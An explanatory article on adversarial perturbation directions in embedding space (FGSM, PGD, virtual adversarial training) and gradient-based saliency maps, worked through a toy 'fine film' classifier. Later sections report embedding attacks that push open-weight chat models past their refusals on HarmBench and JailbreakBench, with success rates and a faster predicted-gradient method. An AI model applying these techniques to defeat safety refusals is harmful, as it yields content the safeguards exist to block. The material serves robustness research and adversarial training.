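# Adversarial perturbation directions and input sensitivity maps for language models

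## Words as vectors, and what it means to perturb them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that causes the model to make an error. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014 for image classifiers, and other researchers soon applied the idea to text. In a language model, the change can be made to the text itself or to the vectors of numbers into which the model first converts the text. The vectors are more convenient to perturb because calculus applies to them. A derivative gives the direction in which a small shift raises the error fastest. It also indicates which parts of the input the output depends on most, and a sensitivity map, often called a saliency map, shows this dependence as a value for each word or coordinate. However, nearly all possible vectors don't correspond to any word, so a shift that produces an error may not match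 any text that a person could type.

### From text to numbers

Language models process text as tokens, which *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines as units of input that are usually, though not always, made up of pieces smaller than words. Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build the vocabulary, or set of tokens. As *Tokenization* (University of Washington, 2026) describes it, the procedure starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. A common word such as "film" usually ends up as one token, while a rare or misspelt word breaks into several. A typing error therefore tends to replace one token with a different sequence of tokens, which is a substantial change to the model's input.

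Each token has a row in a table, and this row is its embedding. Training sets the values in the table along with the rest of the model's weights. In Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, the table has about 128,000 rows, one per token, and 16,384 columns, one per coordinate. A toy table with five tokens and two coordinates is enough to show the mechanics:

| Token | Embedding |
|---|---|
| fine | (0, 0) |
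| okay | (0.3, −0.4) |
| dull | (1, 1) |
| plot | (3, −0.5) |
| film | (−1, −3) |

Looking up a row can also be written as a multiplication, which is useful when taking derivatives. A token's one-hot vector has one entry for each item in the vocabulary, with 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. For "film", the fifth token here, it is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying this vector by the table cancels the first four rows and leaves (−1, −3), the row for "film". The multiplication gives the same result as the lookup for every token, but it also works for mixtures of one-hot vectors. For example, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) yields (0.5, 0.5), a point halfway between "fine" and "dull" where no token lies.

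Almost every point in embedding space corresponds to no token. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens occupies only 128,000 isolated points in a continuous space, and the model's later layers will process a vector from anywhere else in the same way. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for vLLM, software that runs language models, states that embeddings usually come from the lookup table but that a model can also process embeddings outside its token vocabulary. The table has only one row for "film" wherever the word appears, so word order must be encoded separately. The simplest method adds a second vector, which encodes the position, to each token's embedding.

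### Loss, gradient and size

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the right answer. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The gradient of a function of many variables is the vector of its derivatives, one per variable. It points in the direction of the function's greatest increase (Tsvetkov, 2022, lecture slides). Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input embeddings instead. Moving the embeddings along this gradient increases the loss, at least for small steps.

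The size of a perturbation depends on which norm, or measure of vector length, we use. For the vector (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm, which is the ordinary straight-line length, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, 0.4, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.7. The so-called L0 norm is the number of nonzero coordinates, 2. A budget ε, the largest size a perturbation may have, therefore means little unless we know the norm. In a space of 16,384 dimensions, a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.001 can have an L2 norm as large as 0.128, because √16,384 is 128.

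An adversarial example is an input with such a perturbation added, and the literature defines the search for one in two ways. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) adds a perturbation r to a word's embedding w and looks for the r that maximises the loss while ‖r‖ ≤ ε. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) defines the search as finding the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ at which the model puts the altered input x′ in a chosen wrong class. The first search shows how much a change of limited size can raise the loss, and the second shows how close the nearest error of the chosen kind is. The survey also distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong class, from attacks that accept any wrong class, though the two are the same when there are only two labels.

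The same ε in the same norm can allow different amounts of total perturbation, depending on whether it limits the whole input or each token. Sato and colleagues concatenate the perturbations of all the words in a sentence into one vector and limit its length to ε. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) limits the perturbation of each token's embedding to ε separately. If both use the L2 norm, a ten-token input can move up to √10, or about 3.2, times as far in total under the per-token limit.

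### Pixels and words

For images, the budget limits how far each colour value of a pixel can move. These values are commonly stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and changing them by a few steps leaves a valid image that looks much the same to a person. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports results for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, which let each value move by at most four or eight steps. An attacker who has computed a harmful shift can adjust it to whole steps, save the file and submit it, usually with little loss of effect. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) links the ease of attacking vision models to the continuity of the pixel domain, which lets gradient-based optimisation run smoothly.

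Only the input that the attacker controls has to be continuous. The image tokenizers in the 2026 study convert a picture into discrete codes, much as a text tokenizer converts a sentence into tokens. The attack adjusts the pixels to push the encoder's output so far from its original position that the codes change. Classifiers built on these tokenizers were highly vulnerable, so the discrete step inside the model did not protect them from an attacker who could adjust the pixels.

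A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A vector very close to the embedding of "fine" is almost never the embedding of any token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the L∞ distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbor. The smallest distance is 0.030 and the median is 0.106, while the perturbations under study have budgets of 0.001 to 0.002. Even the larger budget is only 7% of the smallest distance, so no perturbation of that size can turn one token into another, and rounding (replacing the perturbed vector with the nearest token embedding) returns the original word. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) also reports experiments in which perturbations changed the vectors substantially but left the recovered tokens unchanged.

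This makes ε harder to interpret for text than for images. For images, a small ε is used as a proxy for a change that a person would not notice. People don't see embeddings, so an ε of 0.002 has no such meaning for text, and the most natural remaining way to judge its size is to compare it with the distance to other tokens.

One could instead measure the size of a change on the text itself, but this is also difficult. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) calls it a great challenge to define a valid threat model for text, that is, to state which changes an attacker may make, because the altered sentence should keep its meaning. Most attacks in the literature replace tokens or characters. Token replacements are usually limited to substitutes with similar embeddings, which is a reasonable filter but doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Similar spelling doesn't guarantee it either.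 Chanakya and colleagues found in 2024 that altering one character can turn a word into a different word, causing a text-to-image model to draw a different object. It is hard to call that an error, since the picture fits the new word.

The number of candidate texts is a further obstacle. If an attacker can append ten tokens to a prompt, a vocabulary of 30,522 allows about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible endings, and each additional token multiplies that number by 30,522. Searching through these endings repeatedly during training would take too much computation, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, which perturbs the embeddings instead. An embedding perturbation needs little more than one gradient, which training computes anyway. But as Sato and colleagues point out, there is no obvious way to turn the perturbed vectors back into a sentence that a person can inspect.

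### Who can change the vectors

An embedding attack changes the vectors directly, which requires access to the model's internals, while a text attack changes only the text. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, on their own hardware. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that customers of a closed model usually have to give it natural language. They add that different models have different embedding spaces, so a perturbation computed on one model does not carry over directly to another. Models that also accept images are a partial exception to the natural-language restriction, because image input is continuous, unlike text input.

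Some servers do accept vectors from outside. vLLM's server takes embeddings in place of text, or mixed with it, if the operator starts it with a particular option. The documentation advises operators to enable the option only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar option and lists access to the model's embedding layer, or to a compatible embedding model, as a prerequisite.

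Being able to submit vectors to a model is different from knowing its weights, though the usual terms tend to merge the two. Goyal and colleagues, like most of the field, divide attacks into white-box ones, where the attacker has the model's parameters, and black-box ones, where the attacker can only send queries and study the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists an attacker's capabilities and knowledge under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks, and a presentation by Vassilev includes control of the model and query access among the capabilities.

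The separation matters when a company builds a service on an open-weight model and offers the public a text box. An outsider can download the same weights, compute every gradient and know which shift of the vectors would cause an error, but cannot enter that shift into the text box. The outsider has to find tokens that have the same effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the distance between an optimised vector and the nearest tokens is often larger than the attack can tolerate.

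Embedding attacks are a direct threat mostly when people misuse a model they already run. Such a person has nobody to hide the change from and so, as Schwinn and colleagues point out, does not need to keep the perturbation within any limit. Tight limits matter more to researchers who want to know how stable a model's output is around a given input, and to developers who use adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss.

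### The "fine film" example

Take a classifier that sorts two-word film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and uses the five embeddings in the table. The input is "fine film", and the correct label is "favourable". Let (x, y) be the vector in first place and (u, v) the vector in second place. The score S is the log-odds of the wrong label, that is, the natural logarithm of the probability of "unfavourable" divided by the probability of "favourable":

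S = −1 + 2x + y − x² + 0.2u − 0.1v

The classifier makes an error when S is above 0, because the wrong label is then more probable. The clean input has x = y = 0 for "fine" and u = −1, v = −3 for "film", so S = −1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.9. The classifier therefore gives "unfavourable" a probability of about 29% and is correct.

The loss for this input is ln(1 + eˢ), about 0.34 at the clean point. It rises whenever S rises, so a search for perturbations that increase the loss can use S instead, which is easier to handle. "Fine" is at the origin, also for convenience, so (x, y) describes both a perturbation of the first word and the resulting vector. For example, (0.3, −0.4), whose L2 norm is 0.5, is both the embedding of "okay" and the shift from "fine" to "okay".

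Real classifiers are more complicated than this formula. The formula has no term that multiplies a coordinate of the first word by a coordinate of the second, so each word's effect doesn't depend on the other. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, a word's effect depends on the words around it. The −x² term is realistic in that it makes the slope change along a longer step. S above 0 counts as an error only if the review still means the same as "fine film". If someone types "dull film" instead, the meaning has changed and "unfavourable" is the right answer.

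## How an adversarial direction is computed

To make the classifier call "fine film" unfavourable, we have to raise S by more than 0.9. Shifting the embeddings in the direction of the input gradient raises S the most for a given size of shift, provided the shift is small enough that the classifier is almost linear.

### The best small step

Let s be the clean embeddings of the input, L the loss and r a perturbation of size at most ε. Checking every permitted r is impractical for a neural network, so the usual method replaces the loss near s with a linear approximation:

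L(s + r) ≈ L(s) + g · r

Here g is the input gradient, and g · r is the first-order estimate of the rise in the loss, computed by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Computing g takes a forward pass, which turns the input into an output, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the embeddings.

Under the L2 norm, g · r equals ‖g‖ × ‖r‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. This product is largest when r points the same way as g and has the maximum allowed length, ε, so the best step is r = εg/‖g‖ and the estimated rise is ε‖g‖. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied this step to word embeddings in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, following a linearisation that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed earlier.

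Suppose we perturb only "fine" in the example. The derivative of S is 2 − 2x with respect to x and 1 with respect to y, so at the clean input g = (2, 1), with length √5 ≈ 2.236. A budget of 0.5 gives r = (0.447, 0.224) and an estimated rise of 1.118. The true rise is 0.918, because the −x² term reduces it by 0.447², or 0.2. S goes from −0.9 to 0.018, so the probability of "unfavourable" goes from 29% to just over 50% and the label flips. Using the loss gradient would give the same r, because that gradient is 0.29g here and dividing by its length cancels the factor of 0.29.

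The same numbers give an estimate of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If S were linear, a step of 0.9/2.236 = 0.402 would bring it to 0. Because S is curved, the step in this direction must be 0.488 long, so the budget of 0.5 is barely enough.

Under the L∞ norm, each coordinate of r can take any value between −ε and ε independently of the others. To maximize g · r, we set each coordinate to +ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative. The step is r = ε·sign(g), and the estimated rise is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Researchers call this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and often call the L2 version FGM.

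With ε = 0.5, the sign step for "fine" is (0.5, 0.5), which raises S by 1.25. Its L2 length is 0.707, so it must be shortened to 0.5 for a fair comparison with the gradient step. The shortened step, (0.354, 0.354), raises S by 0.936, slightly more than the gradient step's 0.918. This is possible because the gradient step is the best one only for the linear approximation. The sign step moves less along x, where curvature reduces the increase in S.

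Either step is far more effective than random noise. Miyato and colleagues note that in a high-dimensional space, an average noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With 16,384 coordinates, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically about 1/128 of its length. A random perturbation would need to be roughly 128 times as long to have the same first-order effect, and it would lower the loss half the time.

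### Dividing the budget between words

How far each word moves also depends on whether the budget covers the whole sentence or each token. Under a shared L2 budget ε, Sato and colleagues write the perturbation of word t as r(t) = εg(t)/‖g‖, where g(t) is the gradient for that word and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient for the whole sentence. Each word therefore moves in proportion to its own gradient.

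The gradient for "film" is (0.2, −0.1), a tenth as long as the gradient for "fine". With a shared ε of 0.5, "fine" moves by 0.498 and "film" by 0.050, and "film" contributes 0.011 to the estimated rise in S. If each word has its own ε of 0.5, both move by 0.5, and the contribution from "film" grows to 0.112. Giving each word its own ε therefore makes use of words that would barely move under a shared one. Under the L∞ norm, the two choices give the same result, because ε limits each coordinate separately in both cases.

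*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applies one limit to the perturbation's Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of all the token vectors laid end to end. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) limits the L2 norm for each token separately. *TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) combines the two approaches. It normalises each token's perturbation, multiplies it by a factor that is larger for tokens with larger perturbations, and then applies an overall limit. With this change, the accuracy of a classifier trained on perturbed inputs rose from 70.0% to 73.0% on RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. This is evidence about the constraint's value for training, but not about which constraint produces the most harmful perturbations.

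Researchers can also limit how many coordinates an attacker controls. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker could change only the same 112 of 3,584 coordinates in each token's embedding. Without such a restriction, embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every defence compared. The successful perturbations barely changed the embeddings' length or direction, so a limit on the perturbation's length would probably have had to be very tight to distinguish a good defence from a bad one.

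### What the scale of the embeddings does to ε

The value of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the embedding table. Suppose we multiply all the embeddings in the example by 10 and rewrite the formula for S so that every review keeps the same score. The gradient for "fine" shrinks from (2, 1) to (0.2, 0.1), and a step of 0.5 now raises S by only 0.11. The classifier looks about eight times less sensitive at this ε, even though it treats every text as before. Raising ε to 5 would restore the original result.

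Miyato and colleagues note that a model in training could make perturbations of a fixed size insignificant by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, they normalise the embeddings so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, with words weighted by how often they occur. Normalising also makes ε easier to interpret. They compare methods at ε = 5 on film reviews that average 239 words, with 256 coordinates per word. A normalised review of 239 words has an L2 norm of about √(239 × 256), or 247, so a perturbation of norm 5 is about 2% as large as the embedded review.

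Zhu and colleagues don't require normalised embeddings, so their ε is not comparable with Miyato's. A single scaling factor doesn't make the two comparable, because an embedding table can be stretched along some directions and compressed along others. Fu and Wang study this effect using the singular values of the embedding matrix, which are the factors by which it scales vectors in different directions. For a simplified transformer, they prove a bound on the error under attack that is lower when the singular values are neither very large nor very small.

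### Taking several steps

The one-step formulas use the gradient at the clean input, and that gradient becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. (The name comes from minimisation; here the steps go uphill.) As Zhu and colleagues write it out for embeddings, the procedure is:

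1. Start from a small random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient at the perturbed input.
3. Divide the gradient by its length, multiply it by a step size α, and add the result to the perturbation.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, scale it back to length ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times.

For an L∞ budget, step 3 uses the sign of the gradient and step 4 clips each coordinate to [−ε, ε]. The random start lets repeated runs explore different parts of the permitted region.

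Here is a run on "fine" with ε = 0.5 and α = 0.25, starting from the clean input for simplicity:

| Step | Gradient used | (x, y) after the step | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | −0.900 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.224, 0.112) | −0.391 |
| 2 | (1.553, 1) | (0.434, 0.247) | 0.027 |
| 3 | (1.132, 1) | (0.416, 0.277) | 0.036 |
| 4 | (1.167, 1) | (0.405, 0.293) | 0.039 |

The third step gives (0.621, 0.413), which has length 0.746, and the projection shortens it. The run converges to (0.387, 0.316), where S is 0.041. At that point the gradient is parallel to the perturbation, so another step only lengthens the perturbation and the projection undoes the change. One step had already reached 0.018, and the gain from further steps is small because this classifier is nearly linear.

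The gain from taking more steps can be much larger on language models. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*) perturbed the embeddings of requests that three open-weight chat models normally refuse and counted how often a model then complied. On Qwen2.5-3B, a single sign step succeeded on 24.5% of the prompts and ten PGD steps on 72.1%. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 18.6% and 49.3%. Computation rises in proportion to the number of steps, and on Qwen2.5-3B throughput fell from 6.3 perturbations a second to 0.6.

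This extra computation still influences which methods people use. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on formal logic, applied the FreeLB method to its smaller model but dropped it for the larger one, because several passes per batch would have multiplied the training time. A consistency method that required less computation had given the smaller model the same score as FreeLB.

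When a perturbation is computed in several steps, the function must also stay the same from one step to the next. During training, many models use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on every pass, so each gradient would be computed on a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the same part switched off for all the steps of one perturbation.

### Perturbing without a label

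All these steps need the correct label, since the loss depends on it. Virtual adversarial perturbation needs no label, because it looks for the small shift that changes the model's output distribution the most, whatever the right answer is. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(r) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum is over the labels, where p is a label's probability on the clean input and q is its probability on the perturbed input. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

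The one-step formula fails here because, as *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) explains, D has its minimum at r = 0, so its gradient there is always 0. The direction has to come from the curvature instead. For small r, D(r) is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In this case, H is also the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to the embeddings. The r of length ε that maximizes this expression lies along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction that H stretches the most.

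Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, according to *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). Ten tokens with 16,384 coordinates each would give H about 27 billion entries. The method therefore uses power iteration, which starts from a random vector d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result and repeats. Each multiplication enlarges the part of d along the dominant eigenvector relative to the rest, unless d is exactly perpendicular to that eigenvector. The method can do this without building H. Since the gradient of D is 0 at the clean input, the gradient at a tiny shift ξd is approximately ξHd, which one backward pass computes. *Virtual Adversarial Training* reports that a single iteration was enough for high performance on various benchmarks, and Miyato and colleagues also use one iteration for text.

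The example suggests why one iteration may be enough. With two labels, H is the product of the two probabilities, 0.206, times the matrix ggᵀ, which has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Multiplying any d by this matrix gives a multiple of g = (2, 1), so the first iteration already finds the right line. With C labels, H stretches at most C − 1 independent directions, so power iteration has few directions to separate when there are few labels.

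However, the approximation ½ rᵀHr is the same for r and −r, even though the two shifts can have different effects. The shift (0.447, 0.224) raises the probability of "unfavourable" to just over 50% and gives a divergence of 0.096. The opposite shift gives a larger divergence, 0.143, but it lowers that probability to 10%, making the classifier more confident of the correct answer. With one iteration, which of the two shifts the method returns depends on the random starting vector. This matters little if the goal is to keep the output stable under any small shift, but it means that a virtual adversarial perturbation doesn't necessarily cause an error.

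### How regular the directions are

Every method so far computes a new direction for each input. If the directions followed a pattern across inputs, an attacker could avoid most of that computation, and a developer might be able to protect the model against perturbations along a few known directions.

The simplest pattern would be a universal perturbation, which *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) defines as one that works on arbitrary inputs. The toy classifier has none for the first word, at least among small steps, although inputs that are close together can share a direction that fails further away. Adding (0.447, 0.224) to "okay" instead of "fine" still raises S, by 0.65. Adding it to "plot" lowers S by 1.77, because the −x² term has reversed the slope by x = 3.

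Some indirect evidence suggests that perturbations carry over between sentences in real models. Li and Qiu store a perturbation for each token in the vocabulary and use it as the starting point whenever the token appears in another sentence. Replacing the stored starting points with random ones lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 73.0% on RTE and from 88.0% to 87.5% on MRPC, a dataset of paraphrases. They also added the stored perturbations from one task to the embedding table and then trained normally on a different task. Accuracy on RTE was 69.0% with perturbations from MRPC, against 63.5% with the original table. This suggests that a token's perturbation contains something reusable. But these accuracies were measured after further training, so we can't tell whether the gradients of one token point the same way in different sentences.

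Adversarial directions could also vary between inputs and still stay within a small set of dimensions. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the directions for any single input are limited in this way. A classifier with C classes has C output scores, and each score has one gradient with respect to the input. The gradient of any loss computed from the scores is a weighted sum of these C gradients, so the best small step lies in a space of at most C dimensions, however many coordinates the input has. This is a strong restriction for a two-class review classifier, but for a model that scores 128,000 possible next tokens, the bound exceeds the 16,384 coordinates of a token's embedding and so does not restrict a perturbation of a single token.

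The proof also doesn't show that different inputs share the same few dimensions, because the C gradients change from one input to the next, as they do between the steps of a PGD run. Liu and colleagues found better evidence of sharing in their attack experiments. They collected gradients from a reference model on separate data, learned a low-dimensional space from them, and confined attacks on other models to that space. The attacks became more effective and needed fewer queries. But the models were image classifiers, and embeddings have no obvious reason to share the regularities of images, such as similar values in neighbouring pixels.

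Ciosek and colleagues test whether a simple rule can predict a language model's gradient from the model's own intermediate results. They take a hidden state h, the vector that a middle layer computes for a token, and predict the gradient direction as Ah + b. They fit the matrix A and the vector b on prompts for which they have computed the true gradients, and use the same A and b for all inputs. An attack then needs only part of a forward pass and a matrix multiplication, with no backward pass.

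Their theory explains why a linear rule could work. In an idealised, infinitely wide network, hidden states and input gradients are jointly normally distributed, so the best prediction of one from the other is linear. For A and b to be the same at every input, the means and covariances must also be the same at every input. The proof ensures this by using an embedding built from sines and cosines. Ciosek and colleagues don't claim that real transformers have this property. In the theory, the randomness comes from the network's initial weights, whereas the experiments fit A and b over many prompts for one trained network. Regression still gives the best linear predictor in that setting, but that predictor isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

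The main comparison on Qwen3-4B used prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and left out those that the model answered without any perturbation:

| One sign step on Qwen3-4B | Success rate | Perturbations per second | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| Predicted gradient | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |

Using predicted gradients is twelve times as fast but works about half as often. A predictor must first be trained for a specific model, layer, objective and kind of prompt, and retrained when any of these changes. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, training took between 159 and 260 seconds, so the method saved time only after about 1,300 to 2,100 perturbations.

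In the Qwen2.5-3B test, predicted gradients agreed moderately with exact ones, with an average cosine between 0.33 and 0.43. By the formula for the L2 step, a perturbation at that angle achieves 33% to 43% of the best first-order rise. A random direction in a space this large would have a cosine close to 0, so the hidden state carries information about the gradient. But the errors appear to add up over several steps. On Qwen3-4B, ten PGD steps raised the success rate to 35.6% with exact gradients but lowered it to 3.9% with predicted ones. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, predicted gradients succeeded on none of 50 prompts against the same model, while ten steps with exact gradients succeeded on 30%.

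Directions that matched the exact gradient less closely sometimes succeeded more often. With a single L2 step on Qwen2.5-3B, the exact gradient succeeded on 6.1% of the HarmBench prompts. A predictor trained on HarmBench succeeded on 12.6%, and one trained on JailbreakBench on 20.7%, even though the second predictor's cosine with the exact gradient was lower (0.33, against 0.39 for the first). The same effect appeared in the toy example, where a step that deviated from the gradient did slightly better than the gradient step of equal length. Success rates are therefore a poor measure of how well a predictor has captured the gradient. Ciosek and colleagues also chose ε by how quickly predicted gradients produced successes, so it may not have been the best value for the exact gradient.

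These results show a regular relation between hidden states and gradients, but they don't show that the gradients themselves are alike. If the matrix A has high rank, different hidden states can lead to completely different directions. A direct test of a universal direction would use b alone, the same vector for every input, but the published comparisons don't include that baseline. They also don't include random embedding perturbations of equal size, so any perturbation of that size might produce some of the 6.8%. All the prompts were requests that the model should refuse, which could make the gradients more alike than they would be across ordinary text.

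Any regularity may also hold only within a single model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that attacks on the input data transfer to other models, while attacks on a model's internal representations do not. This is consistent with having to train a new predictor for each model, since two models can process the same sentence in much the same way but represent it in unrelated coordinates.

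## How a sensitivity map is computed

A backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every coordinate of every token. An attacker uses these derivatives to choose a shift. A sensitivity map usually condenses them into one value per token, so a person can see which words the output depends on. There are several ways to condense them, and the two simplest rank the words in "fine film" in opposite order.

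### The table of derivatives

For an input of n tokens with d coordinates each, the input gradient is a table with n rows and d columns. This table is too large to read, since even a ten-token input to Llama 3.1 405B gives 163,840 derivatives. A single embedding coordinate also rarely has a meaning that a person could name.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which deals with hidden triggers in text classifiers, computes the table for the logit of the predicted class. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The method then reduces each row of the table to its L2 norm. Doing the same for the score S in the example gives:

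| Token | First coordinate | Second coordinate | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 2 | 1 | 2.236 |
| film | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.224 |

This gradient norm is the largest first-order increase in the output per unit of shift when only that token's vector is shifted. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's influence this way.

The map's norm should suit the budget's norm. For an L∞ budget, the map should use the L1 norm of each row, which is 3 for "fine" and 0.3 for "film". *GBC* (2026), a method for tuning systems of several cooperating models, uses L1 norms.

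One backward pass computes the sensitivities for all the tokens. In an example timed by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds. The backward pass was fast because it skipped the derivatives with respect to the model's weights, which are needed only for training.

### Gradient times input

Another common map multiplies each derivative by the corresponding coordinate and adds the products for each token. For "film" this gives 0.2 × (−1) + (−0.1) × (−3) = 0.1. For "fine" it gives 0, because both of its coordinates are 0. "Film" now ranks above "fine", although its gradient norm is one tenth as large.

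Gradient times input is the first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero. The vector for "Fine" is already zero, so shrinking it changes nothing. The gradient norm measures the effect of moving the vector a short way in the worst direction, wherever it starts. The gradient norm is therefore the relevant map for finding where a model is exposed to small embedding perturbations.

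Gradient times input keeps a sign, which the norm loses. The positive value for "film" means that the word's vector pushes the review slightly towards "unfavourable". Some implementations lose the sign too. The version that Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues use for comparison takes the L2 norm of the products instead of adding them. For "film" the products are −0.2 and 0.3, so the score becomes 0.361, which reflects neither the sign nor the partial cancellation between the products.

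A more serious weakness is that the result depends on the choice of origin. Suppose we add (1, 0) to every embedding and rewrite the formula for S so that every review keeps its score. The derivatives don't change, but "fine" is now at (1, 0) and "film" at (0, −3), so gradient times input gives 2 and 0.3, and the order reverses. The original 0 for "fine" therefore depended on the coordinate system as much as on the classifier. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) criticises gradient times input, and methods that use the zero vector as a reference point, for this dependence on the origin.

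### Integrated gradients

Both maps use derivatives at a single point, which can be misleading where the function flattens out. For example, the first word of "dull film" is at (1, 1). The derivative of S with respect to x is 2 − 2x, which is 0 at x = 1. Gradient times input therefore gives the x coordinate of "dull" a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 1 raised S by 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address this by averaging the derivatives along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline s′, an input meant to contain no information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input s and gives coordinate i the score

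IGᵢ = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂sᵢ (s′ + α(s − s′)) dα

where F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's score is the sum over its coordinates. For "dull film" with a baseline of all zeros, the derivative along x falls steadily from 2 to 0 and averages 1, so the x coordinate gets the full 1.

The scores of all the coordinates add up to F(s) − F(s′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In "dull film", "dull" scores 2 and "film" scores 0.1, which add up to the 2.1 rise in S from −1 at the baseline to 1.1. The gradient norm lacks this property, so its values can't be read as shares of the change in F.

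In practice, a sum over m points approximates the integral, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking that the scores add up to roughly that value. With 20 points, their formula gives the x coordinate of "dull" a score of 0.95 instead of 1. For a highly nonlinear translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 points.

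For "fine film" and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives the same map as gradient times input, with scores of 0 for "fine" and 0.1 for "film". The factor sᵢ − s′ᵢ is 0 for both coordinates of "fine", so its score is 0 whatever the derivatives along the path are. Any word whose embedding equals the baseline gets a score of 0 for the same reason.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small norm, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. They concede that an input of zero vectors isn't valid text, whereas the black image they use as a baseline for pictures is a valid image. Their argument fails in the example because "fine" carries the sentiment of the review but has an embedding of zero.

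Another possible baseline is the average of the five embeddings in the table, (0.66, −0.58). With this baseline for both words, "fine" scores −0.304 and "film" scores −0.090. "Fine" now has the larger effect, and its negative sign makes sense because a favourable word should lower the score for "unfavourable" compared with an average word. The two scores again add up to the difference in S between the input and the baseline, −0.394. Completeness holds for each of these baselines, so we can't use it to decide which one is right.

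This map also stays the same under the change of coordinates that altered the earlier one. Adding (1, 0) to every embedding moves the average by (1, 0) too, so the differences sᵢ − s′ᵢ don't change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists the general property as an axiom of integrated gradients. The scores stay the same if the input and the baseline are shifted or stretched together and the model is adjusted to match. A zero-vector baseline doesn't meet this condition because it stays fixed when the embeddings shift.

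One can also draw many baselines at random and average the results. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the scores then add up to the difference between the output and the mean output over the baselines. This avoids relying on one arbitrary baseline, but one still has to choose the distribution to draw from.

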